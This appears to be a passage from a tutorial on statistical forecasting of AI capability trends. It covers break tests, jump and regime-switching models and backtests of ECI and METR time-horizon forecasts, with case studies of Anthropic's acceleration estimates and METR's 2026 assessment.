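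A threshold meant for long series is unreliable with only 13 changes, but a forecaster can check the break by shuffling the changes. If the pace never shifted and the changes were independent, every ordering would be equally likely. Fewer than 1% of orderings contain a break as sharp as the real one, even when the forecaster searches each ordering for its best date. The ECI's break is therefore unlikely to result just from searching for the best date. It may still depend partly on where the record begins, because the flat quarters of 2023 come right after GPT-4.

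### Deciding how many breaks there were

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error, subject to a minimum length for each segment. It can reuse results from shorter records instead of trying every combination, because the best way to divide the first ten quarters is also part of the best way to divide a longer record whose last segment starts in the eleventh. The forecaster then tests one break against none, two against one, and so on, using thresholds that allow for the search at each step.

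In the ECI, the best candidate for a second break comes after the fourth quarter of 2024, between the three large gains in the second to fourth quarters and the six smaller gains that followed. Its F statistic is 5.2, below the threshold of about 10 for a second break, so the procedure stops at one break.

Information criteria are an alternative to repeated tests. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

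BIC = n log(s²) + k log(n)

where s² is the mean squared error and k now counts everything the forecaster estimated. Each extra break adds two to k, one for its date and one for the new average. Epoch AI uses BIC to choose between a straight line and a line with one bend when it compares curves for AI progress. The next table applies BIC and the stricter AICc to the ECI changes, with segments of at least three quarters.

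| Breaks | Squared error | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| 1 | 20.5 | 16.2 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 13.3 | 44.7 |

For BIC and AICc, the lowest value is best. BIC keeps falling as the forecaster adds breaks because its penalty is too small for 13 observations, so a forecaster who relied on it would divide three years of data into four regimes. AICc and the Bai–Perron procedure both select one break.

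### Why the newest value is the hardest to judge

If a break occurred just before the latest value, only one observation follows it. The forecaster can check whether that value lies outside the forecast interval, but cannot tell which kind of jump it represents.

Estimating a new slope takes at least two scores, and with only two, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in both. If the errors are independent with standard deviation u, and the scores are Δ years apart, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of u√2/Δ. When u is 2 points and the scores are two months apart, that is about 17 points a year, which is more than the ECI's rate of progress. When they are a year apart, it is 2.8 points a year.

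Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when its newest model scored far above the trend.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but limited access to selected partners, mainly because of the model's ability to hack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced a test for acceleration. The company built its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable, because few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones.

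For each model, Anthropic kept only the best-scoring configuration, and it dropped models that did not raise the company's own frontier. It then fitted two joined straight lines to the remaining scores and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Because the right breakpoint was unknown, it tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

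| Breakpoint | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slope barely depends on the breakpoint, so almost all the disagreement comes from the later slope. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only the two months up to Mythos Preview, so the choice of date for Mythos Preview matters. Anthropic announced it 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6, but staff began using an early version on February 24, 19 days after that release. Spreading the same gain over 19 days would make the slope more than three times as steep, although the early version may have scored lower.

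Anthropic checked the result in two ways. It recalculated the ratio after removing groups of benchmarks and models, and it refitted the whole index at each earlier release date using only the data available then. The second check, a walk-forward test, is meant to detect whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears, perhaps because developers first test it on the benchmarks it does best on. If so, a break at the newest model would be weak evidence that the trend has changed.

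Anthropic concluded that its trend had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. Its greatest source of uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. Most were too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few results helped determine its score. The published error bars come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Because these refits share most of their data, their spread for a simple average would be only half of what new sets of benchmarks would produce. Unless the company corrected for this, the already large error bars are probably too narrow.

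Detecting a bend also doesn't identify its cause. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said that the AI models of the time had helped little. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company calculated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, because research also needs computing power for experiments. The interviews were Anthropic's most direct evidence, but it said it could publish little to support them because the research details were sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information. It also said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

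### Where later models landed

The first new evidence came nine days later, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic extended the straight line through its frontier models up to Opus 4.6, and this line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of it, while Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above.

Opus 4.7 could not change the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and the calculation drops models that do not advance the frontier. A forecaster who looked only at the frontier would have missed its score, which was the best available clue to the kind of break. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took the score as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size. If so, the jump was a level shift from moving to a larger class of model, and progress within each class was continuing at the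 old pace.

The next few releases did not settle whether the trend had broken. Anthropic (2026) judged in May that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In June, Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.29, a new record but on the long-run trend line, and Anthropic interpreted it as continued improvement without compounding acceleration. Claude Mythos 5.1 followed in September and was on the trend of the Mythos models. That trend includes Mythos Preview, so being on it is different from being on the earlier trend, which Mythos Preview had departed from.

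As late as September 22, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration that the company could attribute to AI. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's estimate of the speed-up rose from a factor of at least 1.5 in that card to about 1.7 in a later one.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

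Between August 12 and October 29, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate was that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

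This is far below the 4.3 from the break at Opus 4.6 and close to the 1.86 that Anthropic obtained in April with the break at Opus 4.5, which gave the newest model less influence on the estimate.

The new evidence also counts against a pure level shift. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still fit a single step at Mythos Preview, but that METR's scores for unreleased models rule it out. A step combined with a smaller acceleration remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways with the help of Claude Opus 5.5 and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data well. The two descriptions give similar scores for today but different forecasts. If the old slope is 15 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 adds 28.5 points over the next year and a ratio of 1.63 adds 24.5.

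The cause of the break is more disputed than the break itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a larger role in late 2025. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

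In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation using only public data. The 2024 ECI break was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept their old pace until late 2025, then also sped up by a factor of about two, so the frontier as a whole did not double its pace twice. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. That would suggest a faster but steady pace from now on, whereas AI that increasingly speeds up its own development could raise the pace again. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, which is consistent with part of the change being specific to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR explained the gap by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its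 rivals' models.

The estimate mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that crossing it requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. She concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic had said in its public risk report in August that the acceleration was not yet twofold, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

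Anthropic changed its position within days. According to Cotra, the company said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticised the company's system card for Mythos 5.2 for still not treating the threshold as met. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic did treat it as met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. No break test could have settled whether the true ratio was above 2, since METR's interval extends well to both sides of 2. The decision therefore rested on a forecast, which depended on whether the new slope would last.

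### How much history to keep

Once a forecaster accepts that a break has occurred, the next question is which data to use for estimating the new pace. METR's own doubling times for the time horizon show how much this matters:

| Data used | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |

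The shortest window gives a year-ahead forecast almost five times as high as the longest, but it is also the least certain. METR publishes a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report had already suggested a doubling time of three to five months since 2024, though from only six data points.

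The obvious rule is to discard everything from before the break. The econometricians Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that this isn't always best, because old data add bias but reduce noise. Suppose that the average change shifted by δ, that individual changes have a standard deviation of σ, and that n changes have arrived since the break. Averaging those n changes gives an estimate of the new pace with a mean squared error of σ²/n. Including m changes from before the break gives

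σ²/(m + n) + (mδ/(m + n))²

The first part is smaller than before, but the second is the squared bias. Comparing the two errors shows that the old changes help only if

(δ/σ)² < 1/m + 1/n

If a forecaster has two changes from after the break, it helps to include one from before the break when the average change has shifted by less than about 1.2 standard deviations. In the ECI, the average change rose by 3.9 points and the later changes have a standard deviation of 1.6. That is a shift of about 2.4 standard deviations, so the forecaster should drop the early data. When a break is small or doubtful, the forecaster should keep more of the early data.

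In practice, the forecaster doesn't know the date or the size of the break well enough to apply the formula exactly. Averaging forecasts from several windows avoids depending on one guess. For the ECI, forecasts for the second quarter of 2027 based on the last 4, 7, 10 and 13 changes are 177.5, 177.3, 177.0 and 173.6, which average 176.3.

Another approach is to leave the old model alone and correct its output. Clements and Hendry found that shifts in a series' average or trend cause most serious forecast failures, while changes in the AR weights do less harm. Their remedy, intercept correction, adds the latest forecast error to the next forecasts. In the invented index with a change of slope, the old line stands at 108 when the index reaches 117, so the correction adds 9 to the line's next value of 110 and produces 119. In general,

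line_(t+1) + (x_t - line_t) = x_t + β

where β is the line's slope. Intercept correction therefore turns a trend line into a random walk with drift, and after a change of pace the forecaster still has to re-estimate β.

The correction also carries the noise in the latest value into the forecast. If a level shift of J has occurred and the noise is independent with variance σ², the uncorrected forecast has a mean squared error of J² + σ², and the corrected one has 2σ². The correction therefore reduces the expected squared error only if the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the noise. Averaging the last few errors reduces the noise but delays the full correction.

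### The probability of another jump

These methods adapt to a break that has already happened. A forecaster also needs to allow for the next one, which would be almost impossible under a random walk with normal errors.

The simplest approach is to count. The 13 quarterly changes in the ECI contain one clear episode, the rise of late 2024. Suppose that each quarter has the same unknown chance p of a jump, and that before seeing the data the forecaster considered every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s jumps in n quarters, the probability of no jump in the next quarter is (n - s + 1)/(n + 2). Each further quarter without a jump adds one to both numbers. With s = 1 and n = 13, the probability of four quarters without a jump is

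13/15 × 14/16 × 15/17 × 16/18 = 0.595

so the probability of at least one jump in the next year is about 40%. This figure depends heavily on how the forecaster counts:

| Jumps counted in 13 quarters | Chance of at least one in the next four |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 55% |

All three counts are defensible. The third and fourth quarters of 2024 each brought a gain of more than 6 points, so they could count as two jumps. A forecaster who regards the whole episode as a change of slope might count none. The result also depends on the prior. Using the raw frequency of 1/13 gives 27%, and a common alternative prior, which puts more weight on very low and very high values of p, gives 34%.

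A jump model adds this chance to the random walk:

x_t - x_(t-1) = β + J n_t + e_t

where n_t is 1 in a quarter with a jump and 0 otherwise. The economist Robert Merton used a model of this kind for share prices in 1976. For the ECI, the last six changes give an ordinary pace of 3.30 points a quarter, with a standard deviation of 1.11. The two large quarters of 2024 brought about 6 points more than this pace would have, so J = 6 is a reasonable guess. With one jump counted and normal errors, the forecasts for the second quarter of 2027 are:

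| Model | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace, no jumps | 175.7 | 171.0 to 180.4 |
| Ordinary pace with possible jumps | 178.0 | 171.7 to 188.9 |

Allowing for a jump moves the median by only about 2 points but raises the upper limit of the interval by 8.5. The chance of a score above 180.4 increases from 5% to about a third. The size of the jump is estimated from a single event, so the upper limit is rough.

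Regime-switching models describe breaks that last. In the model that the economist James Hamilton introduced in 1989 for recessions and recoveries, a series moves between hidden states, each with its own average, and has a fixed probability of switching every quarter. The ECI changes suggest a slow state averaging 0.08 points and a fast one averaging 4.00. The frontier has stayed in the fast state through eight successive transitions. With a uniform prior on the probability of leaving, the chance of leaving next quarter is 1/10, and the forecast change is 0.9 × 4.00 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 3.6 points.

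This model can forecast a return to the slow pace but not a move to an even faster one, because it has only the states the forecaster gave it. Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) removed this limit. Their model treats the averages and variances of past regimes as draws from a common distribution and draws new ones at each future break, so a future regime can differ from all earlier ones. But the ECI has only two past regimes, which provide very little information about that distribution, so the forecaster's assumptions would largely determine the forecast.

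### Jumps in other technologies

Other technologies offer a larger sample. AI Impacts surveyed almost forty historical trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a hundred years of progress at once, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The large jumps include the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per kilogram, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

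The survey shows that very large jumps occur, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often. AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps, often because someone had suggested one, so jumps are probably more common in its sample than in technology generally. The survey also provides little evidence about jumps as small as those in AI. At the ECI's recent pace of about 16 points a year, the assumed jump of 6 points equals less than five months of progress.

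### Whether the rate of jumps is stable

Every estimate in the last two sections assumes that the chance of jumps, or at least the rules for how regimes change, stays stable. AI progress may break this stationarity assumption too. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress may require AI to make researchers about ten times as productive, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. If AI keeps increasing the amount of research a company can do, important discoveries could come more often, or in so many small steps that progress becomes faster but smoother. Cotra adds that easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up, so even holding a faster pace constant requires ever more help from AI.

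A forecaster could let the jump rate change over time, for example by giving recent quarters more weight, but this makes a short record even shorter. If only the last six quarterly changes count and none was a jump, a uniform prior gives a 36% chance of at least one jump in the next four quarters, almost as high as the 40% from one jump in 13 changes. With only six observations, the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

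The forecaster could instead assign a probability that the jump rate itself will change, but the ECI contains no known example of such a change. The forecaster would have to base that probability on a judgment about AI research, and 40% is best treated as a starting point.

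## How trend forecasts of AI capability have scored

Forecasters usually test these methods with a backtest, which fits a model to data up to a past date and scores its forecasts against what came later.

### Backtesting the running example

In an expanding-window backtest, the forecaster fits a model to a minimum amount of data, makes a forecast, then adds the next observation and refits the model. For the ECI, the first fit can use the six quarters up to the second quarter of 2024. Continuing to the end of the record gives eight forecasts for one quarter ahead and five for a year ahead. The forecaster scores each horizon separately because a method that is accurate one quarter ahead may be inaccurate a year ahead. The scores below are mean absolute errors, the average size of the misses in ECI points.

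| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Yule–Walker on raw scores | 8.4 | 23.1 |
| Least squares on raw scores | 7.7 | over 14,000 |
| No change | 4.1 | 14.4 |
| Random walk with drift | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| AR(1) on changes (Yule–Walker) | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Latest change repeats | 1.7 | 7.6 |

A forecasting model should at least beat the no-change forecast, but neither model of the raw scores does. Most of the least-squares model's error comes from its first fit. After a year of flat scores and one quarter of gains, it put a weight of 11.7 on the last value and so forecast a score of 171 for the next quarter and about 70,600 for a year later. Over the last five quarters, its average error was 1.4 points, close to the 1.1 of the random walk with drift.

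A forecast of no change is easy to beat because the frontier only rises. A random walk with drift is harder to beat, and the AR model of the changes barely improves on it. The two are equally accurate one quarter ahead. The AR model is 0.8 points better on average a year ahead, but about 75% of that advantage comes from a single forecast, made after the large gain in the third quarter of 2024, which another large gain happened to follow. The year-ahead forecasts also overlap, so their five errors are far from independent.

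A backtest should also check that a method's 90% intervals contain the outcome about nine times out of ten. The random walk's 90% intervals for one quarter ahead contained seven of the eight outcomes and missed the third quarter of 2024, when the reasoning models arrived. That result is consistent with 90% coverage, but a method whose intervals contain only 70% of outcomes would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. Forecasts can also be biased even when their intervals have good coverage. Seven of the eight outcomes were above the central forecast, because it used the average of all past changes, which lagged behind the new pace.

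These errors are probably too small, because the backtest used the September 2026 edition of the index throughout instead of the edition available on each forecast date.

### Eight curves on four measures

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI ran a larger backtest comparing curves fitted to a measure of capability, y, against time, t, in years since the first observation.

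| Curve | Equation | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Two separate lines | One line each for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A step and a new pace |
| Line with at most one bend | BIC decides whether to include the bend | A new pace from a date found in the data |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c log t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
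| Power law | y = a + b(t + t_0)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b e^(ct) | Growth by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t_0 - t) | An infinite value at the date t_0 |

The first of the four measures was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two with item response theory, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

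The first training window ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. At each step, Epoch AI calculated the root mean squared error for the next data point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Before the test, it had chosen six months as the main horizon because that was far enough ahead to be useful but short enough for the limited record. Its broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, which included using only record-setting models and using only the main numbered releases.

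Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and rose roughly two to three times as fast as the other. On WeirdML, a single line forecast best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not trained their models for WeirdML's restricted conditions, but adds that the data cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect.

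Epoch AI tested how robust each winning curve was by dropping one observation at a time (or a tenth of the record, for daily data) and checking whether another curve would have won. Several accelerating curves came close on each measure, so the study supports acceleration but doesn't establish which accelerating curve is right.

The win for two lines also partly reflects hindsight. In June 2024, when the ECI test begins, OpenAI had not released a reasoning model, so no forecaster could have known that a second line would be needed or which models belonged on it. Even at the end of September, the ECI data included only one record-setting reasoning model, which is too few to fit a line. The curve with at most one bend better indicates what a forecaster could have achieved, because its bend has to be estimated from the data, and it was not the overall winner. The study also didn't test an AR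 model or a no-change forecast, so it shows which curve describes the trend best, but not whether any curve beats a random walk with drift.

### ARIMA against the no-change forecast

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) directly tested ARIMA on AI scores in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They kept the models fixed and let the questions change. For example, they asked a model to classify patents granted in each year from 2006 to 2024 and treated its yearly scores as a time series. They did this for 19 open models and 12 sets of dated questions, forecasting each model's score on the next year's or month's questions. They repeated the monthly test on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems, using published results for 28 models.

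Their forecasts included simple exponential smoothing, which averages past scores with weights that shrink with age, and damped Holt, which adds a trend that gradually fades. Chronos-2 is a general-purpose neural network for forecasting time series. AICc chose the order of each ARIMA model. The mean absolute errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
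|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Damped Holt | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| No change | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

ARIMA's error was 13% larger than the no-change forecast's on the yearly series and 21% larger on LiveCodeBench, but 18% smaller on the other monthly series. It probably did better there because it combines several past months, which averages out some of the chance variation in monthly scores. That variation is larger than in yearly scores because a month has fewer questions. Exponential smoothing, a simpler method, also averages over past months, and it beat ARIMA in all three columns.

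The average of all past scores came last every time. A stationary model's forecasts return to this average, so the result is consistent with Yule–Walker's poor performance on the raw ECI.

However, these results don't apply directly to the frontier. A fixed model isn't expected to improve over time, and its score can rise or fall as the questions change. GPT-5.6 models scored better on newer questions in a test about the news and worse in a test about scientific citations. A no-change forecast can be right on average for such series, but for the ECI frontier it can only be right or too low. The study supports the narrower conclusion that extra AR terms don't reliably improve forecasts on short, noisy series of benchmark scores.

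A forecast with a smaller error isn't always more useful. On the monthly series, forecasting no change had a 20% smaller error than forecasting the average of past scores, but it was worse at picking the model that would do best the following month. Thomas and colleagues found that most of its advantage came from errors shared by all 19 models, such as those caused by an unusually hard month. Removing these shared errors reduced the advantage to 3%.

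### A plateau forecast for the time horizon

Published forecasts are a stricter test than backtests, because nobody can adjust them after seeing the result. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) challenged METR's claim of exponential growth. The paper fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts slowing down, was June 6, 2025.

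Ge and colleagues' curve matched the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 instead of 340. But they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they measured errors in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its line to logarithms. Fitting in minutes also gives the newest models most of the influence, because a 10% error is 14 minutes for GPT-5 and less than a second for the earliest models.

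The logistic curve was fitted to a version of METR's data that gave o3, from April 2025, a horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5, from August, 138 minutes. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, so it must have been roughly between these values at its inflection point in June. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at that point, which implies a ceiling of about 3 to 4.6 hours, or about 5 to 8 hours in version 1.1 of METR's data, using Costa's conversion between versions.

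The paper's data ended with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released on November 19, 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later, with a horizon of 5.3 hours in version 1.1. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on the date printed on the preprint. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, well above the implied ceiling of eight, although the confidence interval extended down to 5.3 hours. By May, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, which suggests that horizons had not levelled off at eight.

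Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of forecasts that wrongly expected a growth trend to flatten. The criticism is accurate for the fitted curve, but it is harsh on the paper as a whole, whose stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to provide a rigorous forecast. The version for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, keeps that aim and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

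The paper's second model was consistent with the result for Opus 4.6. It multiplies a logistic curve for language models' basic ability by a term for reasoning's contribution. The inflection point for basic ability was in November 2024, and the one for reasoning was due in June 2026. The model therefore gave nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until July 2026, then a plateau. The plateau has not appeared so far. Faisal's estimate of the doubling time this autumn was 3.6 months, about half METR's original figure.

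Ge and colleagues also proved that multiplying several evenly spaced logistic curves produces growth that can look exponential until the last curve flattens. On this view, each breakthrough eventually stops adding growth, and the trend continues only if another follows. The failure of one fitted curve doesn't refute that argument. But in the simplified version they analyse, the percentage growth rate falls as each curve levels off, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter.

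Astral Codex Ten proposes that anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend should by default expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of t/(T + t) of changing within the next t years. If the current era of AI began in 2019, T is about seven, and the chance of a change within two years is 2/9, or 22%. If it began with the reasoning models of September 2024, the chance is 47%. The result therefore depends on which past changes the forecaster counts as breaks.

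### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours, as Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

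Within about two months she thought the forecast was much too low. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than double the record from ten weeks earlier, and she now guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

The new estimate alone didn't require such a large revision. Reaching 24 hours by the end of the year meant doubling about every six months, which implied a horizon of about 7 hours for a model released in early February, well inside the 95% interval for Opus 4.6. Cotra relied more on the individual results. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. AI agents had also completed much larger, precisely specified projects, such as writing a web browser. An AR model fitted to the horizons would not have used this evidence, because its only new input would have been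 one noisy horizon estimate.

METR's test also limited how well anyone could score the forecast. Even the January median was above 16 hours, the most that version 1.1 could measure reliably. METR has since added longer tasks, but a reading from the new suite isn't strictly comparable with the forecast. Anyone forecasting a benchmark result should therefore check that the benchmark can measure the predicted value and specify which version will be used to score the forecast.

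### The three-year projection in A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended a straight line through the capabilities of frontier models. The line rises by 0.55 units a year on their scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) and reaches about 4.4 by October 2028, which they converted to a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). On the ECI scale, the line rises by about 13 points a year and reaches about 192.

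After one year, the projection is running low. It implies an ECI of about 167 in early November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The 7-point gap is about six months of progress at the projected pace. For the projected score of 192 in October 2028 to be right, frontier progress would have to slow to about 9 points a year.

The researchers also tested the method as of September 2024, a date they chose as the worst possible moment because reasoning models were just appearing. It would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The random walk fitted to the quarterly ECI series did far worse at nearly the same date, missing the fourth quarter of 2024 by 11 points, because it estimated the earlier pace at only 3 points a year. In the researchers' own data, the frontier had been rising by 0.352 units a year before the break, or about 8 ECI points. A better estimate of the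 earlier pace would have made the break much less surprising.

Methods that detect a break quickly can also raise false alarms. In simulations with ordinary noise, one method usually detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two or three months. But when the pace never changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. On the real data, it estimated a 1.95-fold increase in pace in spring 2024, just below its twofold alarm threshold.

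### Why past data can't rule faster growth in or out

Some forecasters expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Their main reasons are conceptual. A very long project can usually be divided into shorter ones, so an AI system that reliably completes tasks that take a few weeks might manage projects of almost any length. The measured horizons provide little evidence either way.

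Suppose the horizon doubled four times in the past two years. An exponential curve with a doubling every six months fits this, but so does a faster curve whose first doubling took seven months and whose later doublings each took 10% less time than the one before. The two curves start and end at the same points and differ by less than 15% halfway through. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, so no realistic set of measurements could distinguish them. Two years from now, the exponential curve will have risen another 16-fold and the faster one about 130-fold, and the faster one becomes infinite less than two years after that.

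Picking the best-fitting curve is therefore a poor way to make a long-range forecast. Epoch AI found the same in its backtest, where several accelerating curves did well over six months even though their long-range forecasts are completely different.

### Scoring the running forecasts

The ECI forecasts in the worked example used data up to the second quarter of 2026, and scores for the third quarter are now available. The record holder was GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis tested in early September (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Lee reported an ECI of 166 for it, but by November Bogaart and colleagues were using a revised score of 169.

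| Method | Forecast for Q3 2026 | Error if the score is 166 | Error if the score is 169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yule–Walker on raw scores | 158.3 | -7.7 | -10.7 |
| No change | 162.5 | -3.5 | -6.5 |
| Random walk with drift | 165.3 | -0.7 | -3.7 |
| AR(1) on changes | 165.9 | -0.1 | -3.1 |
| Least squares on raw scores | 167.2 | +1.2 | -1.8 |

Against Lee's figure, the AR model of the changes was the most accurate and almost exactly right. Against the revised figure, least squares on the raw scores was the most accurate. Yule–Walker on the raw scores was the least accurate against both, and did worse than assuming no change.

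Neither column is a fair comparison, because the forecasts started from the September 1 edition of the index and the outcomes come from later editions. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol 161.06 in the September 1 edition, while Lee's edition gave Sol 162 and put Astra 4 points higher. If the whole scale had shifted, Astra's score on the original scale would be about 165.1, and the random walk with drift would be the most accurate forecast. Lee's rounding alone makes this estimate uncertain by a point in either direction, which is more than the difference between the two leading forecasts.

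The scores kept rising between editions. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 164 in Lee's edition to 166 in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). An upward revision favours whichever forecast was highest, which helps explain the late success of least squares. The estimation method has changed too. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version with better-justified uncertainty estimates. In November, Tim H raised a problem with how it handles perfect scores in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026). Scoring an old forecast properly would require either Astra's result on the old scale or a forecast recalculated from the new edition's history.

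The outcome also depends on which index the forecaster uses. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 fewer than Fable 5.1. A forecaster using that index would have listed a different record holder for the same quarter.

The fourth quarter isn't over, but Fable 5.2's score of 174 is already above all the forecasts for the quarter. Least squares predicted 172.3, the AR model of the changes 169.0, and the random walk with drift 168.1. The random walk's 90% interval ran from 161.9 to 174.3, which narrowly includes the score. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at 167.9 on the release date, and 174 is almost exactly the upper limit of its 90% prediction interval.

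The fourth-quarter gain looks less dramatic when both scores come from the same edition. In November's figures, Fable 5.2 was 5 points above Astra. The average change up to the second quarter was 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so a 5-point gain is about one standard deviation above average. Much of the random walk's apparent miss in the fourth quarter had already appeared in the third, when its forecast was 3.7 points below Astra's revised score.

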